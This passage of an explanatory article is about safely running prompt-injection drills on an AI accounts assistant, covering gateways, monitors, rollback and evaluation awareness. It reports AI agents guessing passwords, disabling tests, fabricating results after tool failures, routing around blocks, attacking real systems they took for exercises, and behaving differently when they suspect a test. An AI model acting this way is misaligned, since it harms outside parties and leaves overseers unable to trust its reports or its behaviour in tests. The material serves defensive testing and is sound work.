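Strict rules can be very effective at blocking forbidden actions. In customer-service tests by Sankar and colleagues, unguarded agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbade, while agents behind the gateway carried out none. In a separate set of tests, hidden instructions succeeded 22.3% of the time without the gateway and 3.8% with it. But the share of ordinary tasks completed in those tests also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the researchers had given the agents no permission to change anything. An accounts assistant under the same rules couldn't pay anyone, so a drill would reveal little about how it behaves in service. The assistant's gateway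 therefore has to keep releasing ordinary payments during the drill.

### Rules, classifiers and people

Fixed rules work well for payments because the tool call states the amount and the account. They are harder to write for emails or computer commands, whose effects depend on the context. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a language model reviews such calls.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that screens an agent's tool calls before they run. File reads and other calls that can't change anything run without review, as do edits inside the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, in which a fast filter flags doubtful calls and a slower check reconsiders them. The slower check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it let more dangerous ones through. On 52 real cases in which Claude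 had overstepped its instructions, the full process missed 17%. The sample is small, but a team can use a miss rate like this to estimate how many harmful calls might get through during a drill.

Human reviewers may miss more dangerous actions than an automated check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who approved or refused an agent's requests during a coding session. The researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

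Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison, and the testers had no work of their own at risk, so a clerk handling the firm's money might do better than they did. Still, a clerk who approves dozens of payments a day shouldn't be the only safeguard in a drill. If the team wants to test the clerk too, it can place its own hold after the clerk's approval. The team then learns whether the clerk would have let the payment through, and the money stays in the account.

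### What the team can still take back

A gateway can prevent most harmful actions by stopping the call. If it releases a call by mistake, the team's options depend on the action.

| What the team can do | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent it | Emailing the payroll file to a stranger | Only before the email leaves |
| Cancel it | A payment scheduled for tomorrow | Only until the bank processes it |
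| Undo it | A new entry in the firm's payee list | Only if nobody has acted on the entry |
| Only compensate for it | A payment that another firm has received | A refund may be slow, partial or refused |
| None of these | Deceiving a clerk, when the drill measures whether the clerk believes it | Stopping the deception also stops the test |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rates 536 agent tools on a similar scale and classes 115 (57%) of the 203 that could change something as irreversible. These are draft ratings, and people disagree about them. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, only 75 matched, and most of the others moved towards "harder to reverse".

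Waghmare and Sufi count an action as fully reversible only if somebody recorded the earlier state, the person or agent undoing the action can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An email fails the last condition as soon as the recipient reads it.

Even a successful undo can cause damage. In their file tests, restoring a saved copy always erased any edits a colleague had made since it was saved. If an accounts team removed a fraudulent payee by restoring that morning's list, it would also remove a genuine supplier that a clerk had added at noon. Deleting only the fraudulent entry is safer.

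### Undo and rollback for agents

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for building undo into the software that runs agents' actions. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action by its result than in advance, so an agent could act first if its user could reverse the result. To undo a call, GoEX uses a reverse call supplied by a developer or written by a language model. It can also leave a database change provisional until the user accepts it.

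Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. For these, GoEX relies on "damage confinement", which means limiting the worst outcome in advance. A user might let the agent read email but not send it, or access a messaging service but not a bank.

In a drill, the team should hold every call it can before it takes effect, and use undo only for the calls it fails to hold. Letting calls run and undoing the harmful ones later makes much less sense in a drill than in ordinary work, because the team is deliberately provoking a harmful action, whereas most of an agent's ordinary actions are what the user wanted.

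Newer systems hold some actions and undo others. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The software makes the reservations immediately but holds the email until the whole booking has succeeded. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other reservations and discards the email. In tests of this kind of hold, the software released all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones.

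This works only if someone has correctly marked email as irreversible. The hotel also sees the reservation before the team cancels it, and a bank may investigate a payment that the team later recalls.

*POLAR* (2026) describes two related systems. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions for a separate undo agent.

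The team has to reset the agent as well as the systems it changed. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always remove recent events from an agent's context, but can only partly reverse their effects on the world. If the team deletes the fraudulent payee but not the conversation, the assistant may keep treating the supplier as approved. The assistant may also pay a genuine invoice twice if the team resets the conversation but not the ledger. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its environment together to avoid such mismatches.

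Few agent systems offer anything like this. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and rollback of external effects was even rarer.

The team also needs to find out what happened before reversing anything. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) warns that an error message doesn't prove a remote system did nothing. The bank may have made the payment but lost the connection before confirming it, so the team should check the account before asking for a refund or letting the assistant try again.

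### What to tell the agent after a block

After blocking the £4,800 payment, the gateway can return the real reason (a rule forbids it), a generic error such as "request failed", or a false confirmation that the payment went through. What the rest of the drill tests depends on which reply the agent receives.

An honest refusal tests whether the agent respects a limit it knows about. Explaining the refusal generally helps. When Sankar and colleagues' gateway named the broken rule and gave a hint, instead of just saying that the call hadn't run, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719 and the number of actions that agents managed to correct rose from 34 to 48.

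*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents and found that they tried to cross a gate in only 5 of 90 steps. The same agent accounted for all five. In one run, that agent had seven requests refused before it reported that it needed confirmation.

The effect varies greatly between models. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a search tool explained why it was refusing to answer unanswerable questions. Three models then went from declining 24.4% of those questions to declining 83.7%, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 went only from 1.4% to 3.2%. Declining to answer a question is very different from abandoning a payment, so a firm has to test its own assistant.

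A plain error tests how the assistant handles an obstacle it can't explain. The assistant may retry, as in *Permission Denied* (2026), where coding agents that ran into a network block had an average of 10.5 requests denied per trial. It may also try another way to complete the task. When Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive at Anthropic, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode stopped it.

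*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this persistence by giving coding agents obstacles that only a person could remove, such as a source folder they had no permission to change. In 98.6% of these runs the agents gathered enough evidence to know they needed help, yet in a third they kept going until they ran out of steps. Some guessed passwords or disabled tests. Giving the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person cut the share of runs that used up their steps from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share of runs with undesired requests like these from 3.89% to 0.68%. One model rarely used the tool, so the gateway still has to stop whatever the assistant tries next.

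Of these replies, only a false success shows what the assistant would do after the theft, because it hides the block. The assistant might then mark the invoice as paid or write to the supplier, so the gateway has to hold those actions too.

A badly made confirmation can also cause a failure that the team then blames on the assistant. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested a model with tool replies that lacked the information it needed. With typical standing instructions, the model never answered dishonestly when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% of its answers were dishonest when the tool reported success with the value blanked out. In most of those cases, the model made something up or passed on the unusable value. They tested failed lookups, mostly on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the rates may not apply to blocked payments. But an assistant that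 receives a confirmation without a reference number might well invent one.

If the firm's payments normally wait for release, it may be better for the gateway to reply that the payment is queued. This is true, and the assistant would get the same reply in normal operation. Atomix gives its agents a similar reply when it holds an email.

Whichever reply the team chooses, it should record the first harmful call separately from later calls. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* notes that counts of attempts with and without a gate are comparable only up to the first blocked request, because after that the agents are responding to different events. For example, an assistant that attempts a blocked payment ten times hasn't failed ten times as badly as one that pays a thief once.

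### Stopping the whole task

The team can avoid choosing a reply by ending the run. The classifier that Anthropic announced on 31 August 2026 blocks an escape attempt, alerts a human and ends the task. It does the same when a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

Anthropic built a modified version for training, where a model might otherwise learn to evade the monitor. Anthropic also asks outside evaluators to give their own monitors the scope of each exercise, so the monitors can detect a violation and end the run.

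Ending the task gives the agent no chance to look for a way around the block, but the team doesn't learn how it would have reacted. That is probably a good trade for a first drill on a live accounts assistant. The team can study the assistant's reaction later in a copy of the system.

When auto mode refuses an action, it lets the agent continue and returns the reason with an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, it calls in the user. When Anthropic replayed three of its summer incidents through auto mode, the classifier would have denied 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal research model's.

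Anthropic suggests the figure was low because the research model's run looked unusually like a normal hacking exercise, and the classifier was instructed not to block intended activity in such exercises. A firm could make the same mistake by setting its gateway to allow anything that belongs to an authorised drill. It should exempt particular accounts and recipients instead.

These percentages come from recordings of runs in which no actions were blocked, so they don't show how each attack would have ended with blocking in place. To find out, Anthropic restarted a limited number of runs from a blocked action. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, and the research model rarely continued its attack. One early block might have stopped the research model, but Anthropic couldn't rely on this because only 7% of that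 model's actions were blocked.

An agent's stated reasoning can mislead a reviewer, so the auto-mode classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic also reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the incidents. This is encouraging, but Anthropic built the monitors after learning about most of those incidents, so a different kind of failure would be a harder test.

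### What a gateway misses

Reading a file can do harm before the agent takes any action that could be blocked. Auto mode exempts file reads, which is reasonable for source code but not for payroll data. A gateway can require approval to open the payroll file, but if opening it is part of the assistant's job, the team still needs a decoy file.

A gateway can at least consider what an agent has already read when it checks the agent's next action. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that treats any outgoing call as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. On recordings of 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular action, the guard would have stopped all 29, while a rule that checked only calls that change something would have stopped 18. The guard added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The 11 attacks that the simpler rule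 missed all involved web requests, which look like reading but can also send information out. An accounts assistant reads private data all day, so the firm would need a good list of approved recipients to keep the guard from stopping most of the assistant's email.

Harm can also build up through steps that are individually permitted. The assistant might pay the £4,800 in ten instalments of £480, each below the approval limit. Sankar and colleagues' gateway can apply rules to the history of calls as well as the current one, so a firm could limit the total that any new payee receives in a week. *Cordon* holds a task's outside effects and checks them together before releasing any. Both approaches depend on somebody having anticipated the pattern.

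Finally, an agent can act through channels that bypass the gateway. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) identifies 15 paths from an agent's decision to its effect. A simple gateway in front of the agent's tools reliably checks only one of them. Five escape every control above the kernel, the core of the operating system. One of these five is a background program that keeps running after the call that started it ends, like the ones Ash left running in *Agents of Chaos*.

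Controls in the kernel can cover far more paths, but they record low-level file and network operations without showing which tool or task caused them. They also miss any actions their developers haven't connected to them. Toyoda and colleagues concluded that 8 of 15 actions, including all seven tool calls, bypassed one such control. They tested only four of the 15 paths and inferred the rest from the systems' designs.

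A control's position also affects what it can check. According to *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026), a wrapper around a tool receives all the details of a call but not its network destination. A firm may therefore need several controls to apply one rule.

For payments, keeping the bank key in the connector closes most of the other routes, because an assistant that gets around the gateway still can't authorise a transfer. The team can look for remaining gaps by giving the assistant a day of harmless work and comparing the gateway's log with the bank's and mail server's records. If a payment or email is missing from the log, it took a route the gateway doesn't cover, and the team has to close that route before sending the poisoned invoice.

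## When the agent recognises the test

The safeguards that keep a drill harmless can also reveal that it is a drill. The accounts assistant may notice that a payment confirmation looks wrong, that a supplier has no history with the firm or that the mailbox is unusually tidy, and conclude that somebody is testing it. If it ignores the hidden instructions only for that reason, the security team will record a pass for an assistant that might still pay a real thief.

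### Detecting a test, saying so and acting on it

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for three things. Detection is an agent's ability to tell a test from ordinary use when asked. Stated suspicion is an unprompted remark, in the agent's reasoning or output, that it may be being tested. Changed behaviour is whatever the agent does differently because it thinks it is being tested. Only changed behaviour distorts a drill's result, and it is the hardest of the three to measure.

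To measure how well a model recognises tests, testers show it the record of a finished task and ask whether the record came from a test or from real use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that the question itself suggests a test. A high score therefore shows that the record contains clues, but not that the model would have looked for them during a task such as processing an invoice.

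To detect stated suspicion, a second model searches the agent's reasoning and output for remarks that it may be in a test. This misses any suspicion the agent doesn't write down. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant evaluation awareness and didn't always put it into words. A remark also doesn't establish that the agent firmly believes it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that models often mentioned a possible test, carried on with the task and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real.

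Measuring how recognising a test changes an agent's behaviour requires an experiment. The tester runs the same task under two conditions that differ only in what the agent believes about its situation, then compares the results. Researchers try to change that belief by adding a sentence to the instructions or by altering the model's internal activity.

A model can score high on one of these measures and low on another. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues studied 37 open models, whose weights anyone can download, in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026). Of these, 24 did better than chance at sorting 500 chat transcripts into tests and real use. The best model scored 0.714, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People had scored 0.819 in an earlier study.

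Much of this apparent skill came from recognising the layout of a benchmark question. When the researchers put real uses in benchmark layouts and tests in casual wording, the best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, close to guessing. An accounts drill contains no exam questions, so a score from chat transcripts is weak evidence of whether the assistant would recognise a fake invoice.

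Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Telling them that a grader would assess the answer cut this to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real cut it to 12.2%. If the models had behaved well only when they thought they were being tested, the second statement should have raised compliance.

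The researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Gemma's accuracy on questions about whether it was being tested fell from 57.5% to 33.8% when the researchers reworded them. A probe still distinguished the test questions from the deployment questions almost perfectly, with a score of at least 0.98. The model's internal activity therefore contained information about its situation that its answers didn't reflect.

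Only one of the 15 correlations between the six measures was significant. Models that were better at detecting tests were less swayed by the framing of harmful requests (ρ = −0.79), the opposite of what one would expect if detecting a test directly changed behaviour. Detection was almost uncorrelated with the strength of the internal signal (ρ = −0.11). Nayan and colleagues had at most 36 models in each comparison, so they could have missed weaker correlations, and they tested fairly small models on text prompts rather than agents with tools. Even so, a firm can't use a vendor's single awareness score to estimate how far off a drill's result is.

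### How safety devices give a drill away

Each method of containing a drill changes something the assistant can see. The AIAIAI.FYI news summary *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to use realistic tool replies and data because inconsistencies can reveal a test. The accounts drill offers several examples.

| Safety device | What the assistant could notice | A less obvious version |
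|---|---|---|
| Stubbed (canned) tool replies | An instant confirmation, or the same reference number twice | Replies modelled on the real service, with its usual delays |
| Blocked writes | A supplier it has just added is missing from the payee list | Ending the run before it can check |
| Decoy records | A payroll full of people whom no other record mentions | Invented staff who also appear in the directory |
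| A copied mailbox | No old threads, newsletters or complaints | Recorded mail with private details replaced |
| A planted temptation | A demand that no supplier would make | An attack modelled on a fraud the firm has already seen |

A clue can affect the assistant's decision only if the assistant sees it before deciding. In the payroll attack, the assistant reads the mailbox, the invoice and the decoy file before it tries to send anything, so the team should spend most of its effort making those convincing. An unconvincing payment confirmation arrives after the assistant has already asked to pay, but it can still distort the results of the rest of the run, and of the next drill if the assistant keeps a memory of it.

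Presenting the temptation too soon also gives the test away. In early versions of *SayDo*, a benchmark of AI models that control robots, models often suspected a test when they met a hazard immediately (Alt, 2026). Alt therefore put one or two harmless tasks from the same work shift before each hazardous one. The accounts team can do the same by letting the assistant process a few ordinary invoices before the poisoned one.

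Extreme requests are hard to disguise. Anthropic used to test its models with scenarios meant to provoke blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. Claude Haiku 4.5 so often said that these looked like tests that Anthropic left the full results out of its system card, the safety report published with the model. Anthropic explained that it didn't trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

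An agent can also recognise a drill from the team's own files. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers, though the benchmark tested web research, not safety. An accounts assistant with access to the shared drive might find the drill plan, so the team should keep it somewhere the assistant can't read.

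### Cues from the task and cues from the environment

Souly and colleagues at AISI divide clues that an agent is being tested into two kinds. Environment cues come from the setting, such as a fake-looking bank confirmation from a tool or the way a simulated user writes. Task cues come from what someone asks the agent to do, such as help frame a colleague.

AISI was testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research when working as coding assistants. It started with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model tests another by playing the user and simulating the tools. Without enough guidance, the model running the test invented suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake replies. AISI therefore inspected the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and built a closer imitation of the agent's tools and instructions.

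To check how closely the simulation matched real use, the researchers collected records of AISI staff using Claude Code. They had a language model summarise the task in each record, then ran the same tasks through the simulation. They showed each model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, in random order, and asked which was more likely to be an evaluation. The best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most models did worse than chance.

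The sabotage scenarios ran in the same simulation, but the models could still tell them from real use. When explaining how, they often cited the sensitive, high-stakes situation. Better tools had removed most of the cues in the environment but not those in the task.

Souly and colleagues think that task cues may sometimes be unavoidable, but that they matter less when the same task occurs in service. If a model suspects a test whenever it meets a certain kind of request, it will suspect one in real use too, so its behaviour in the test still represents its behaviour in service. This helps prompt injection drills, because real accounts departments receive fraudulent invoices, and an assistant that finds the drill's invoice suspicious would probably also suspect a well-made real fraud. It helps less with tests that ask a model to sabotage safety research, because such requests are rare in real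 use.

When nobody asked about tests, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be under test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but AISI couldn't read its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test.

The comparison with real use is encouraging for anyone building a simulated drill, but it covers only one organisation's coding work and models from 2025. All the real records came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated records it had produced itself, so differences in style between models might have made the judgements easier or harder.

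### Real traffic, simulated deployment and traditional tests

In a larger comparison at OpenAI, Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2 in real ChatGPT traffic, in replays of recorded conversations and in traditional tests. The traditional tests included coding benchmarks, mathematics problems and alignment evaluations, which look for misbehaviour such as deception.

To measure detection, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished record and classified it as real or a test. To measure stated suspicion, a monitor looked for reasoning that described the situation as an alignment evaluation. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model's work.

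| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector calls it a test | 5.38% | At most about 14% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model says it is in an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | At most about 0.05% | 1.2% to 26.8%, alignment evaluations only |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | At most about 0.3% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The limits for replayed traffic come from the researchers' finding that its three rates were all within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. This gives firms a strong reason to build drills from recorded work. The detector relied largely on obvious features of the traditional tests, such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". Its false alarms in real traffic mostly involved users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments.

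The table also shows that the detector flagged nearly every alignment evaluation, while the model's outputs identified the situation as an evaluation in at most 26.8% of cases. In the other cases, the model may have suspected a test without its output mentioning it, or it may never have assessed whether it was being tested.

These replays reproduced ordinary chats, though. A security team that inserts hidden instructions into a recorded invoice task adds a cue that the original lacked, so the agent may recognise the test more often than models did in the replays. The team can check for this by asking a separate model to compare the altered record with untouched ones.

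### Does suspicion change what an agent does?

*SayDo* pairs harmless-sounding instructions with a hazard in the scene, such as an order to mix two bottles that turn out to hold bleach and hydrochloric acid. The model gives one answer in the single-turn settings, and in the closed-loop settings it controls a robot step by step and sees the results. Among hazardous episodes with visible reasoning, Alt found signs that the model suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of closed-loop ones. Most of the episodes with these signs came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of its episodes with such signs and 39% of those without.

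Suspicion may not have caused that difference. The two percentages appear to combine all the settings. Suspicion was more common in single-turn episodes, where DeepSeek was also much safer for other reasons. It acted unsafely in 2% of episodes in the simplest chat setting and 80% in the robot simulator. Combining the settings would therefore make episodes with suspicion look safer even if suspicion had no effect.

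A model may both stop and suspect a test because it has noticed the hazard. If it notices bleach beside acid, it has a reason to stop and a reason to wonder whether somebody arranged the bottles. If it misses the hazard, it has neither reason. To separate the effect of suspecting a test from the effect of noticing the hazard, a researcher would have to vary the model's belief that it is being tested while keeping the setting and the hazard the same.

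A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always act more safely. In one run of the bleach task, DeepSeek reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse. It then guessed that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done" and poured.

Experiments at OpenAI suggest that this kind of guess matters more than awareness of being tested in itself. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real service. The agents met a warning, restriction or obstacle partway through long tasks. All six behaved less safely in the evaluations, the opposite of what people usually fear.

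Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Saying only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. The agents did substantially better when told what the evaluation was measuring and substantially worse when told a wrong objective. The gap between evaluation and service was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) had raised the same possibility in March in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. The version on OpenAI's research site includes an example in which a model correctly recognises an alignment evaluation but wrongly concludes that testers reward it for following every instruction. An accounts assistant could make this mistake by taking the drill for a test of how thoroughly it processes invoices. It might then carry out hidden instructions that it would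 have questioned in ordinary work.

A small experiment on a newer model points towards the more familiar fear that agents behave better when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude models in an environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

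This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also hints at what the test is measuring, so the finding doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen. But if the result holds up, Fable 5.2 changes its behaviour in response to a hint that had little effect on the previous version, and a firm can't assume last year's findings apply to an assistant it has just upgraded.

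### Recent system cards

Developers report that their models increasingly recognise tests, but they provide much less information about the effects. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 says it suspects a test significantly more often than earlier models did. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an AI investigator examine the model's internal activity in each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge model scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice.

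Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes these figures from the system card and objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. This omission is serious because awareness could make the model's choices safer or more dangerous than they would be in deployment, and the 43% figure doesn't show which.

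OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra raise a similar problem. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra may respect limits better, or it may have recognised what the evaluation was for, and the two rates alone don't show which. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and that readers should consider this result alongside the findings on the model's awareness of being tested.

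### Making a drill harder to recognise

Using real inputs is the most reliable way for a firm to make a drill harder to recognise. A shadow copy of the agent that reads this morning's mail sees real clutter, suppliers and deadlines. But the team still has to add the attack and block its effects, so the most important parts of the drill remain artificial.

The team can look for remaining cues using AISI's method. The team shows a separate model one record from the drill and one from ordinary work, then asks which is the test and why. It fixes whatever cues the model identifies and repeats the comparison with new pairs. Once the model does no better than chance, the obvious environment cues have probably gone. A more capable agent may still find others, so the team should use a separate model at least as capable as the agent being tested.

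Asking a separate model is safer than adjusting the drill until the assistant stops voicing suspicion. When the model under test mentions a test, Petri can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that this may select conversations in which the tester misses the model's awareness, although they expect the effect to be small with current models. Hobbhahn (2025) warns more generally in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that attempts to reduce awareness may make it harder to see without making it less common.

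Some researchers try to change the model's internal representation of being in a test, using a method called steering. They find a pattern of activity associated with tests and strengthen or weaken it while the model works. Hobbhahn recounts that when Anthropic weakened features linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model said less often that it was being tested and showed more misaligned behaviour. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, because the researchers changed the internal activity themselves. It suggests that Sonnet 4.5 had looked safer in tests partly because it recognised them.

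Steering doesn't have the same effect on every model. Nayan and colleagues found that steering Llama 3.1 8B towards its representation of deployment lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while steering it towards evaluation raised the rate by the same amount. Steering with random patterns had no such effect.

Steering can also have little effect. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama 3.3 70B to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, and steering with the best individual feature they tried recovered 25%. But a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 21%, so a change under steering doesn't prove that awareness of the test was responsible.

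Adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was deployed worked much better, recovering 83% of the loss and bringing accuracy back to about 51%. A firm could do this without access to the model's internals. But the assistant's normal instructions probably don't include a statement that its work is real, so adding one could itself suggest a test. The sentence may also change behaviour by itself, as it did when Nayan and colleagues told models that a harmful request was real.

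Other remedies are available only to developers. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes removing details of particular evaluations and monitoring systems from models' training text. Cam says the case for this still rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. Removing those details would do little about cues that an agent can work out for itself, such as a payee list that fails to update.

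*Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) suggests making real deployment resemble a test. An agent that planned to misbehave only when it was sure it was deployed would then never be sure. The danger is that an agent unsure whether its work is real may treat real people as part of an exercise.

Anthropic takes another approach in its published principles for Claude, asking the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. If training achieved this, it would no longer matter whether the agent recognised a drill. Testers would still need to compare the agent's behaviour in drills with its behaviour in normal use to show that the training had worked.

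### Does awareness make drills worthless?

The case against drills rests on four premises:

1. The assistant can tell a drill from ordinary work.
2. It notices during the drill, before it decides whether to follow the hidden instructions.
3. Having noticed, it behaves better than it would in service.
4. The result of the drill depends on how the assistant decides to behave.

If all four are true, a pass reveals nothing about what the assistant would do with a real fraud.

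Whether an agent can recognise a drill depends heavily on how the team builds it. A detector spotted nearly all of OpenAI's traditional tests, but AISI's imitation of ordinary coding work was hard to distinguish from real work. Most detection scores come from models that were asked to look for a test, so an agent that can recognise a drill when asked may not notice in time during one. Agents also don't always write down their suspicions, so a lack of stated suspicion is only weak evidence that the agent didn't recognise the drill.

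The evidence that agents behave better when they recognise a test is mixed. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 and the experiment on Fable 5.2 support the claim, but Hsu and Arnesen found that agents did worse in evaluations. A failed drill, like a passed one, may therefore not show how an agent would behave in service. An assistant that emails the payroll file because it thinks the tester wants it to has a fault, but perhaps not one that would appear outside the test. When a drill ends in failure, the team should check the assistant's reasoning for guesses about what the test rewards.

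Whether the assistant recognises the test matters when a drill measures its dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice, but not when the drill tests permissions or filters. To check whether the assistant's login can open the payroll folder, or whether the gateway holds a £4,800 payment to an unapproved account, a tester can make the same tool calls with the assistant's credentials, without running the model. If the gateway releases the payment, the firm has found a gap that any hijacked assistant could use, and the assistant's suspicion would not have closed it.

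Leaving the model out also avoids the common mistake of crediting the gateway when a suspicious assistant never asks to pay the unknown account. The gateway had nothing to stop in that case, so the team should record it as untested and send the call itself.

Fixed rules treat a tool call the same way whether or not it is part of a drill. A filter that uses a language model, like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, could judge a payment differently if the account name or the surrounding messages look staged, so the team has to give the filter realistic inputs too.

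## When the agent mistakes reality for a test

An agent can also mistake a real situation for a test. If the accounts assistant recognises a drill, the security team may get a misleading result, but if it decides that a real supplier and bank are part of an exercise, it may send money that it would otherwise have held back.

### Four combinations

A situation is either real or staged, and the agent may take it for either.

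| | The agent takes it to be real | The agent takes it to be a test |
|---|---|---|
| Real situation | Ordinary work | The agent may harm real people while thinking that nobody is affected |
| Staged situation | The result probably carries over to ordinary work | The result may not carry over, but no outsider suffers if the containment holds |

Mistaking reality for a test is much more dangerous than the reverse, because an agent that thinks nobody can lose anything has less reason to stop. An agent that takes a test for real does little harm. For example, the assistant might hold a fake invoice and ask a clerk to check it, as it should with a suspicious real one.

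A live drill makes this mistake easier to make because it mixes real and staged elements. The poisoned invoice is fake, but the clerk, the other suppliers and the bank are real. The assistant could correctly recognise that the invoice is fake and wrongly conclude that the clerk is too. Claude Mythos 5 made an error of this kind when it published a malicious package on PyPI. It correctly recognised that its intended target was simulated, but kept the same belief after it reached the real internet. An unconvincing fake in a live mailbox can therefore lead to real harm as well as weaken the test.

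### Rerunning the incidents with edited evidence

In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the models wrote at some point that the real systems they were attacking were part of the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) is the most detailed attempt to find out whether this explains the attacks.

The researchers cut off the record of an incident at a chosen point, much as testers do when they replay recorded work. They edited the evidence, for example by adding a line to the last tool reply, and had the model continue from there many times. A language model judged whether each continuation still contained the harmful action. When a rerun lasted several steps, a Claude model simulated the tools. The rest of the record stayed the same, so a large difference between two versions in how often the harmful action appeared probably came from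 the edit.

The reruns keep the model's earlier actions in the record, and a model may continue attacking partly because it has already spent hours doing so. The rates therefore don't show how often a fresh run would go wrong. Anthropic is more confident in the comparisons between versions than in any single percentage because it couldn't check all of the automated grading by hand.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

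Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. The researchers reran parts of the attack with three different edits.

| Edit | Any action against the company | Reading only | Changing data, bypassing logins or scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 48% | 21% |
| A domain registration record showing a business several years old | 67% | 50% | 17% |
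| A notice in the system's own output that access is not permitted | 23% | 21% | 2% |
| A forceful note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

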